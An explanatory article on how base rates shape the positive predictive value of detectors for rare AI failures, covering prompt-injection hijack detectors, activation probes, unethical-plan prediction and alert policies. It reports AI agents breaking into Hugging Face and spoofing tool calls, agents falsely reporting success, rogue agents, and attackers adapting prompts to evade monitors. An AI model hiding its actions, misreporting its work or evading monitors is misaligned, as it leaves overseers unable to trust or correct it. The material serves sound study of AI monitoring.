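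Gadhoumi and colleagues also tried counting an alarm as correct only if it came within 12 hours before the emergency. The PPV rose by about 155%, while sensitivity fell by about 10%. The PPV rose despite the stricter rule, and with the same alarms, because they also shortened the period for the other patients. They drew random 12-hour windows from each stay and counted a false positive only if an alarm fell inside the window, which gives a patient much less time to have one than a stay of several days. A reader therefore needs to know both the time window for the event and how long each patient without the event was at risk of a false alarm.

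### AUROC and precision-recall curves

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC because it doesn't depend on prevalence or on the choice of cutoff. But for rare events, most of its value comes from cutoffs nobody would use. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught no events until its false-positive rate reached 1% could still have an AUROC of 0.99. In the running example, it would raise 999 false alerts before finding its first event.

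The usual alternative is a *precision-recall curve*, which plots PPV against sensitivity. The area under it, the AUPRC, is high only if PPV stays high as the detector catches more events. Many researchers recommend the AUPRC when events are rare because a detector that catches them only by raising many false alerts scores badly.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that recommendation. They express both measures in a form that makes them easy to compare. Pick an event at random and set the cutoff at its score. The AUROC is 1 minus the average share of non-events above that cutoff. The AUPRC is 1 minus the average share of alerts above it that are false:

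```
AUROC = 1 − average of [false-positive rate]

AUPRC = 1 − average of [(1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate / alert rate]
```

The AUPRC divides by the alert rate, so it gives more weight to false positives with high scores, where alerts are few. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a non-event that ranks immediately above an event. Correcting any such mistake raises the AUROC by the same amount, but it raises the AUPRC more if the mistake is near the top of the ranking. Whether that is desirable depends on what the detector is for, not on how rare the event is. The top of the ranking matters most when false alerts are especially harmful, but a detector that must avoid missing events needs a measure that gives more weight to events with low scores, and the AUPRC gives them less.

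They also show that the AUPRC can favour groups in which events are more common, because most of the high scores come from those groups. In one simulation, events made up 5% of cases in one group and 1% in another, and the researchers repeatedly chose whichever small random change to the ranking most improved the AUPRC. The ranking improved in the first group and got worse in the second. When they chose changes by AUROC, the ranking improved in both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalences, but supported the argument where the prevalences differed more.

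This is a good argument against preferring the AUPRC automatically, but it doesn't make the AUROC a good measure for a rare-event detector. Once somebody has chosen a cutoff, swapping two neighbouring cases changes the alerts only if the cutoff lies between them, yet both areas also count every other swap. The owner of a safety net learns more from the sensitivity at a manageable alert rate, or from the PPV at the required sensitivity, as in the Barrett's competition.

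The AUPRC is also hard to compare across publications because it depends on prevalence. A detector that flags cases at random has an AUROC of 0.5 in any dataset, but its AUPRC equals the prevalence. One team in the Barrett's competition reported two evaluations of its ensemble of models. The AUROC was 0.83 in the first and 0.82 in the second, while the AUPRC rose from 0.31 to 0.53 and the PPV at 90% sensitivity rose from 1.5% to 16%. The most likely explanation is that neoplasia was more common in the second evaluation.

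Measuring the PPV at a fixed sensitivity is also difficult when events are few, because the cutoff depends on only a handful of them. With 32 events in a test set, the cutoff for 90% sensitivity depends on the three or four with the lowest scores. Another team found its PPV difficult to estimate reliably because it varied so much between subsets of the data.

### Sensitivity and specificity in a new population

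Ben-Haim and Dacso treat sensitivity and specificity as reliably known and only the prevalence as uncertain. But both rates are averages over many kinds of cases, and they change when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a test catches 98% of advanced cancers and 58% of early ones. Among patients at a specialist hospital, where 80% of cancers are advanced, its sensitivity is 90%. In a screening programme where only 20% are advanced, it is 66%. Medical researchers call this a *spectrum effect*. It often accompanies a change in prevalence, because a population in which the disease is rarer may also have milder cases. Adjusting the PPV only for the lower prevalence would then overestimate it.

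The detector may also have learned features specific to the place its data came from, which can lower its performance elsewhere in a way that correcting for prevalence cannot predict. In the Barrett's competition, a University of Tokyo team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 on held-out training images but 0.771 on the organisers' separate development set. Its PPV there at 90% sensitivity was 1.1%, barely better than flagging images at random if negative images outnumbered positive ones by 100 to 1. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals, whereas the organisers' sets came from 12 centres. Some training images also had compression marks that the final test images lacked.

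Visokay and colleagues found that one of their AI-text detectors recognised only 15.1% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark, so they used it only on English pages. Of the two detectors they relied on, one had fewer false positives than the other on government and university pages but more on commercial ones, so neither had a single false-positive rate that would be correct for every type of website.

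When events are rare, a change in the false-positive rate is easy to detect. Nearly all alerts are false, so the alert rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate. In the running example, the detector flags 1,089 cases. If the owner knows only that there are at most 100 events, the false-positive rate must be between 0.99% and 1.09%. A hospital can run a new detector silently for a week and learn its local specificity without labelling any cases.

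Sensitivity has no such shortcut, because it has to be measured on local events that people found without the detector's help. A site that finds ten such events a year needs three years to collect 30. If the detector flagged all 30, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 90% for its sensitivity, assuming the events people found are no easier to detect than the ones they missed.

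## How well do detectors of rare AI failures perform at realistic rates?

Calculating a PPV requires a prevalence, and researchers who test detectors of AI failures usually have to assume one. Some AI companies and auditors have published estimated rates of related events, which give an idea of how rare the failures may be.

### How often the events happen

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of ChatGPT's weekly users and their messages show signs of three kinds of distress.

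| Sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially, because small differences in how such rare conversations are measured have a large effect. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce the estimate for psychosis and mania even if no user had either. OpenAI doesn't give the error rates behind its estimates, but says in a footnote that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. With its error rates unchanged, the detector in the running example would have a PPV for psychosis or mania of 5.9% per user and 0.9% per message.

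These rates cover situations in which a bad answer could do harm. Bad answers themselves must be rarer, and OpenAI gives only relative changes for them, such as a 65% reduction in undesired responses to conversations about severe mental health symptoms. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, 92% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built such tests around cases its models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Even if the model failed in 8% of all such messages, it would fail only 8 times per million messages overall. The detector in the running example would then raise about 1,400 false alerts for each true one.

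Fabricated citations in scientific papers are more common. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit by the company GPTZero that found them in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The share of individual references that are fabricated must be much lower.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) expect successful attacks to be a small and unknown share of sessions, so they calculated PPVs for attack rates from 1% to 10%.

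### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

An agent hijacked by prompt injection, such as instructions planted in an email, has to act through its tools, for example by sending money or data. It therefore makes sense to look for signs of a hijack in the record of its tool calls. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that examine this record after a session ends. An alert sends the session to an analyst, so the sensitivity is the share of hijacks found afterwards, not the share prevented.

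Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that included both normal sessions and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The share strongly affects the PPV. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested themselves had a sensitivity of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. Its PPV would be 96% if 86% of sessions were attacks, 43% if 16% were, and 7.6% if 2% were. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed evaluations that handled this better.

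Their own main test used AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions in five domains, including email, banking and coding. The test portion had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others, of which 225 were hard negatives. For the detectors they trained, they chose cutoffs that flagged 80% of the hijacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta's LlamaFirewall that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck flags a session if it flags any of the session's actions.

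| What the detector uses | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV at a 2% attack rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of tool calls | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Behaviour and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
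| Words in the full record | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

Twenty out of 1,000 sessions would be hijacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would flag about 15 of them and 188 harmless sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Using the order of the calls raises the AUROC only from 0.879 to 0.936, but it more than triples the PPV because the false-positive rate falls by three quarters.

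A PPV of 7.6% could be high enough for a safety net. If finding a hijack is worth 50 needless checks, the threshold probability is about 2%. But an analyst would have to review a fifth of all sessions, and Abbasi and colleagues calculate that at an attack rate of 0.1% the PPV would fall to 0.4%, too low for the alerts to be worth checking. Whether this detector is useful therefore depends on the attack rate, which nobody in the study could measure.

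PPV also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its PPV would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table assumes that 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives, as in the test set, but that share may differ elsewhere.

Failed attacks are harder to classify. The detector flagged 21.8% of sessions in which an attacker planted instructions but the hijack failed. Abbasi and colleagues don't count failed attacks as events, but a security team may want to know about them. Suppose 1,000 sessions include 20 hijacks, 100 failed attacks and 880 ordinary sessions. The detector would raise about 141 alerts, and its PPV would be 11% if only successful hijacks count as events and 26% if failed attacks count too.

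### The detector with no false alerts

The detector that used the words in the record flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Abbasi and colleagues therefore give 77% as the lower limit for its PPV at a 2% attack rate. At a 0.1% attack rate, the lower limit would be about 15%.

Those limits account for chance, but not for the test being too easy. The program that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each category of session. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions, 5% of hijacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Removing all the digits hardly changed the AUROC, so many other words must also have revealed the category.

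Abbasi and colleagues then applied the detectors to another benchmark, AgentDojo, using recorded sessions of five commercial models, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 without an attack. The word-based detector again raised no false alerts, but it also missed every hijack, a failure that could not be seen from its false alerts alone.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector that had a PPV of 7.6% on AgentDrift flagged 22.4% of the ordinary sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones on AgentDojo. Its alerts did not help distinguish the two, so its PPV would be about equal to the attack rate, whatever that rate was.

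Hijacks in AgentDojo can be detected. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others, the AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.996. But the best result again came from a detector that used the words, and five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijack, so the experiment can't show which difference made the earlier detectors fail. Their failure still shows that an excellent score on one benchmark is poor evidence of performance on another.

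AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either benchmark, performed much better. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with both language models. At a 2% attack rate, its PPV would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude. The Claude estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval (20% to 59%) because it depends on only about 15 false alerts. Meta had evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, so these results may be optimistic.

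AlignmentCheck with Claude had a false-positive rate of 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift, using the same prompt and model. At the same attack rate, its PPV was therefore six times as high on AgentDojo as on AgentDrift. A company considering it would learn more from running it silently on its own traffic than from either result.

### When the agent gets new tools

Companies often give their agents new tools, which can disable a detector that relies on tool names. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding some of the names in the test sessions. When about half were hidden, the detector that used the order of tool calls no longer outperformed simpler ones. When all were hidden, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, so its PPV at a 2% attack rate could not have exceeded 2.7%.

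This happened because every tool in the training data was known, so training never adjusted how the detector handled its special input for unknown tools. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the tool names during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% no matter how many names they hid in the test.

That remedy doesn't solve every problem with moving a detector to a new setting. Another detector used a language model's representation of each step, so a new tool name wasn't an unknown input. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% when training and test sessions came from the same five domains. When the researchers tested it on each domain after training it on the other four, the false-positive rate rose to between 4.6% and 10.6% for three domains, and sensitivity fell to 35% and 62% for the other two.

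Restoring a detector's earlier alert rate does not by itself fix this problem, because the detector may still flag the wrong sessions. Abbasi and colleagues reset the cutoffs using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain, so that each detector raised alerts as often as before. This reduced the false alerts, but the sensitivity of the detector that used the order of the calls fell to between 12% and 27%.

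### Many chances for a false alarm

A monitor that checks an agent repeatedly has many opportunities to raise a false alarm during one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the probability of at least one false alarm in n independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of f:

```
chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

for f = 5% and n = 10:  1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%
```

Checks of the same task are seldom independent, so the share of tasks that trigger a false alarm is usually lower than it would be with independent checks, but it can't be below the 5% for a single check. The false-positive rate per check therefore isn't enough to work out how many tasks will trigger a false alarm.

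Gao tested monitors that examine a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The agent attempted each AgentDojo task ten times, and Gao treated the ten attempts as one case. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. Its cutoff was meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, where a case counted if any harmless attempt in it triggered the monitor. At that cutoff, it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt had carried out the attacker's goal. Two other monitors had cutoffs meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, but their actual rates were 19% and 20%.

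Gao had decided beforehand to require 40 such cases, so he calls 38 insufficient. Even so, the monitor would probably have caught at least one of the 38 if its sensitivity had been above about 8%. Its high AUROC came from ranking attempts correctly at cutoffs that would have produced too many false alarms.

Setting a strict cutoff also takes a lot of harmless data. By the rule of three, limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% requires about 60 independent harmless cases, and limiting it to 0.1% requires about 3,000. Another of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so he set no cutoff. Even a 5% limit would be too loose for many uses. If 2% of cases were attacks, a monitor that caught every attack with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a PPV of only 29%.

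### Predicting an unethical act

The detectors of hijacked agents examined finished sessions, whereas *PreAct-Bench* (Xu, da Silva et al., 2026) tested whether language models can predict that a plan will end in an unethical act from only the steps before that act. In one example, a professor with over 300 students sets out to make grading more consistent by drafting a clearer rubric, training the teaching assistants, and creating a final review in which the professor can adjust any grade. In the steps withheld from the models, the professor uses this review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models predicted that the plan would turn unethical.

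The benchmark covers academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. For each task, GPT-5-mini wrote one honest plan and another with a hidden unethical aim, and the researchers then removed wording that revealed the aim. They calculated the PPV for a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests in collections of real chatbot conversations. They acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which agents misbehave and use it only as the closest substitute.

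Xu and colleagues call a monitor *informative* if it misses at most 25% of the unethical plans and has a PPV of at least 70% at that prevalence. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions.

| Model | Unethical plans missed | PPV at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% |
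| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 44.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 52.3% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.1% | 89.6% |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct fell short by less than two percentage points. In single domains, Qwen3-30B-Instruct and GPT-5-mini met the bar for academia and law, while GPT-5.4 met it only for academia. GPT-5-mini's results are hard to interpret because it also wrote the plans. The "Thinking" versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before answering, missed far more unethical plans than the "Instruct" versions. Xu and colleagues examined the reasoning behind these misses and found that the models often relied on formal procedures or evaluated each step separately, without considering what the steps would lead to.

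The 8% prevalence makes the bar easier to meet. At that prevalence, the detector in the running example would have a PPV of 89% and miss 10% of events, so it would easily meet the bar. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's results imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8% and a likelihood ratio of 95, close to the running example's 90. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its PPV would be about 9%. GPT-5.4's perfect PPV is also uncertain. Even if the test included 1,000 honest plans, by the rule of three its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, and its PPV at a prevalence of 0.1% could be as low as 19%.

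The honest plans may also have been too easy to tell from the unethical ones. GPT-5-mini wrote the two plans for each task as a pair and was told to use a somewhat different approach in the unethical one where possible. But many honest professors would draft a rubric, train their assistants and keep the final say over grades, as the dishonest one did. A monitor that flagged those steps would raise false alerts about such professors, and the benchmark may include few honest plans that would reveal this.

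People did well on the same task, with an average F1 score of 0.907 (F1 combines PPV and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1). This score probably overstates how well ordinary reviewers would do, because the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3 and tested people on a set of plans in which far more than 8% were unethical.

Predictions were much worse when the models saw fewer steps. In academia, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's F1 score was 0.88 when it saw every step before the unethical act, but 0.21 when it saw only the first 40%. Most of the evidence came late, which left less time to act on it.

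### Detecting a failure and warning before it begins

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measured this loss of time directly. They distinguished three tasks for a monitor: classifying a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning of a failure before it begins. Only a warning lets a system stop or change the response before any of the failure appears.

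The researchers studied a harmless, easily located failure in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. Three small models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, each answered 3,630 prompts ten times. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels for the test responses. The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations and set the cutoffs so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set triggered an alarm.

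The table shows the results of their simplest probes on prompts from the same sources as the training data. The PPVs and the last row can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a loop | 3.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Loops that triggered an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Healthy responses that triggered an alarm | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| PPV | 37% | 61% | 64% |
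| Detected loops with an alarm before they began | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Flagged responses with an alarm before a real loop | 24% | 36% | 17% |

Mistral's probe has the highest PPV but the fewest useful warnings. Its first alarm usually came after the loop began, with a median delay of 108 tokens. On the other two models, the median first alarm came 172 and 137 tokens before the loop. Response length may explain part of this, because loops on these models usually began after most healthy responses would have ended. The probes still did better than randomly placed alarms, which would have come before the loop in 25% of detected cases for Apertus, 34% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

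The usual measures can be misleading. A trivial rule that flags the last token of every response that reaches the length limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, and its PPV would be between 94% and 99%, higher than any probe's. But it can't raise an alarm until the loop has used up all the available space, so it leaves no time to act, as with the blood pressure index in Lausanne.

De Negri and colleagues also tested the probes on programming and medical prompts, which they had kept out of the training data. Loops were rarer there, at 1.1% of responses for both Llama and Mistral, but more than half of the responses flagged by the simple probes still contained a loop. These probes detected almost every loop and raised an alarm on fewer than 1% of healthy responses. However, they gave advance warning less often than on the earlier prompts, with an alarm preceding only 20% of detected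 loops on Llama and 12% on Mistral. PPV does not reflect this drop, because an alarm raised after a loop begins still counts as a true positive.

### The studies compared

Three further studies help show how much reported PPVs depend on prevalence. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors of agents that go rogue. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue agents with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, for a PPV of 60%. The paper calls this a result at "realistic base rates", but the 8.1% prevalence it uses is only the share of rogue agents in its test set. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 78% of the other agents, so its PPV of 8.9% was barely higher than the prevalence.

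*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success on tasks they failed. A simple text classifier that flagged 10% of runs caught 72% of these false reports, and half of its alerts were correct. False reports therefore made up about 7% of the test runs (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72). The paper recommends using the classifier to choose runs for human review, but describes it as too imprecise to act on its own.

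Kim and colleagues tested language models that check whether references are genuine. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the fabricated ones but also flagged 41.1% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, its PPV would be 4.0%. Access to databases raised its sensitivity to 96.7% and its false-positive rate to 47.8%. The false-positive rate rose because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

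The table recalculates one result from each study for a prevalence of 0.1%, assuming that sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same.

| Study and detector | Event | Unit | Prevalence | PPV | PPV at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues, behaviour and tool counts | Hijacked agent | Finished session | 2% (assumed) | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Unethical act to come | Unfinished plan | 8% (assumed) | 89% | 8.7% |
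| De Negri and colleagues, simple probe on Apertus | Repetitive loop | Response | 3.2% (test set) | 37% | 1.8% |
| *StepShield*, language model as judge | Rogue agent | Agent run | 8.1% (test set) | 60% | 1.7% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, text classifier | False report of success | Agent run | about 7% (test set) | 50% | 1.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Fabricated reference | Reference | 2% (assumed) | 4.0% | 0.2% |

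The reported PPVs range from 4% to 89%, but at a prevalence of 0.1% only one exceeds 2%. The detectors can't be ranked by these PPVs because some of the tasks are much harder than others. The 0.1% rate also doesn't fit every event. Repetitive loops are more common than that in the models De Negri and colleagues tested, while hijacks may be much rarer in a service that few people attack.

The units also differ, because Kim and colleagues measured false positives per reference, while a conference that screens for fabricated references has to decide about a whole paper. Of the language models they tested without extra tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-positive rate, at 5.0%. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one reference in 87% of papers with 40 genuine references.

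### What the studies did not measure in real use

To calculate the PPVs in the table, researchers either applied an assumed prevalence to error rates from a benchmark or used the share of failures in their test data. None of the PPVs comes from investigating the alerts of a detector in service. The researchers did not measure how many real failures the detectors would miss, how well reviewers would recognise the true alerts, or how much harm acting on the alerts would prevent. De Negri and colleagues, for example, released probes that could stop or redirect a model's response, but have not yet tested whether this helps.

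The figures from real services include rates but not the accuracy of the detectors. OpenAI published prevalence estimates without its detectors' error rates, and Anthropic published the 0.05% flag rate of its jailbreak classifiers without the share of flags that were real attacks. The closest thing to a field result comes from the reference checker that the ICLR conference ran on its 2026 submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, the organisers rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and reported a significant false-positive rate. Because they confirmed the fabrications before rejecting a paper, a false alert gave them an extra check to do but did not by itself lead to a rejection.

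## Which parts of the screening logic carry over to AI systems?

The formulas for PPV and NPV apply unchanged to AI systems, and so does the idea of a threshold probability. As in a hospital, the threshold depends on what people do about an alert.

The numbers that go into the formulas are less stable for AI systems. Prevalence and sensitivity can change overnight when attackers find a new method or a company releases a new model, and a single fault can cause hundreds of failures at once.

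### One PPV, several responses

A company that receives an alert about an AI agent can respond in ways ranging from saving the record to closing the user's account. The table gives each response an invented ratio b/c, where b is the gain from responding to a real event and c is the harm of responding to a false alert.

| Response | b / c | Threshold probability | Justified at a PPV of 8.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
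| Save the record for later study | 500 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Ask another model to look | 200 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Ask a person to check | 50 | 2% | Yes |
| Pause until the user confirms the action | 10 | 9.1% | No, but only just |
| Stop the task | 3 | 25% | No |
| Close the user's account | 0.25 | 80% | No |

Stopping every flagged task in the running example would interrupt 999 harmless tasks to stop 90 hijacked ones. Confirming the alerts with a second test raised the PPV to 63% in an earlier example, which would justify stopping the task but not closing the account.

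A response to an alert can be easy to carry out and still do little good. For example, saving a record takes almost no effort, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending money, so it helps little unless somebody uses the record to prevent the next attack.

When there are signs that a ChatGPT user may be in danger or dangerous, OpenAI's mildest response is to have ChatGPT answer more carefully. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use to calm a conversation or withhold harmful details. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without these notes. If that holds in practice, a false alert barely affects the user, so even a very low PPV is good enough for this response.

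Notifying someone else about a user is a more serious step. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small, trained team reviews possible signs of self-harm in a teenager's conversations before the company contacts the parents. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, because it considers silence worse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar process for users who have named an adult to contact. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send a brief notification. The relevant PPV for the recipient is the share of notifications that are justified, which depends on the reviewers as well as the detector.

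Reporting a user to the police requires even stronger evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had detected the account of the suspect in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Police allege that she killed eight people. OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it had sent the account to human reviewers and banned it in June 2025, but had not seen the credible and imminent planning that its rules required for a police referral. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports that the company later said its changed rules would have led to a referral.

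The detector had already found the account, so a more sensitive one would have made no difference. The police heard nothing because the case fell below the threshold for a referral. The outcome alone doesn't prove that this threshold was wrong, because it doesn't show how many similar accounts belonged to harmless people. If one in a thousand such accounts belonged to somebody planning an attack, a rule that caught that person would also report 999 others.

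The threshold for interrupting a company's own experiment should be far lower. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that on 27 June a security tool had raised an alert about agents in the same type of test. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they took offline the software that the agents had compromised, but cyber tests resumed two days later. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about other activity.

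Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June alert was a true positive and would raise the tool's measured PPV, even though it didn't prevent the attack.

### Attackers choose the cases

Tumours don't adapt to screening, but an attacker who finds that a detector blocks one kind of prompt will try another. Suppose attackers add 900 attacks to the 100 in the running example and disguise them so well that the detector flags only 10% of the new ones. The total number of cases stays at 100,000.

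| | Before | During the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 90 | 180 |
| False alerts | 999 | 990 |
| PPV | 8.3% | 15.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 18% |
| Missed events | 10 | 820 |

The number of missed attacks has grown 82-fold. But the PPV has nearly doubled and the number of alerts has risen by just 7%, so anyone who looked only at the alerts would think the detector had improved.

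Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the prompt to get past the defence. They cite work arguing that such attacks are extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to prevent. A detector's sensitivity on a fixed set of attacks is therefore likely to be higher than its sensitivity against someone who is trying to evade it.

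An attacker may also need only one success. If a detector stops 90% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9²⁰), but those attempts would trigger about 18 alerts. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a harmless user would have only about a 0.1% chance of triggering three or more alerts in 20 requests. A company can therefore learn much more from all the alerts on an account than from any single alert.

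This works less well if one person's false alerts have a common cause. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems, so a security engineer could easily cause three false alerts in an afternoon.

### New versions of the model

A detector that reads a model's reasoning can lose sensitivity when a company replaces the model, even if the detector stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

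In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better. But if most of the flags were true positives, halving the monitor's sensitivity would cause a similar drop even if behaviour hadn't changed.

To distinguish these explanations, a developer has to measure the monitor's sensitivity again on the new version's failures, because old transcripts only show how well it recognises the old version's. Even 20 known failures can reveal a large loss of sensitivity. A monitor with 90% sensitivity would catch at least 16 of them about 96% of the time, while one with 50% sensitivity would do so less than 1% of the time. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% would take many more failures.

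Probes need extra care because a new model produces different activations, so developers usually have to retrain them. Safeguards that work through the model's own answers also need new tests. OpenAI tested its notes about warning signs on several models to check that the notes would keep working. On GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, the notes improved OpenAI's measure of safe responses by 39% in difficult cases involving suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in those involving harm to others.

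### Checks by AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can make checks cheap enough that more cases are worth checking. If a correct alert is worth 50 human checks and an AI check costs a thousandth as much as a human one, the threshold for checking a case falls from 2% to 0.002%. That is below the residual risk of 0.01% in the running example, so even the unflagged cases would be worth checking, provided the AI reviewer recognised events as well as a person does. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with Astra, monitoring all outside use of the model that involves tools, at what it calls a significant compute cost.

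Using a cheaper detector to choose the cases can still save most of that cost. Kramár and colleagues tested a combination of a probe and a language model that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as the language model alone.

Reviewing long cases can be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents' work and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

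In one search, the researchers looked for *spoofed* tool calls, in which the transcript shows a different command or result from the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol found clear signs of spoofing in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The researchers then found several cases it had missed, including one by the agent that started the message board used in the attack. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher.

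METR attributes most of the misses to spoofing that was often complex and happened in background processes that were hard for the reviewer to follow. This is a simpler explanation than blind spots shared with the agents under review, although the reviewer, Sol, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The misses show that the reviewer was unreliable, but not that a different company's model would have done better.

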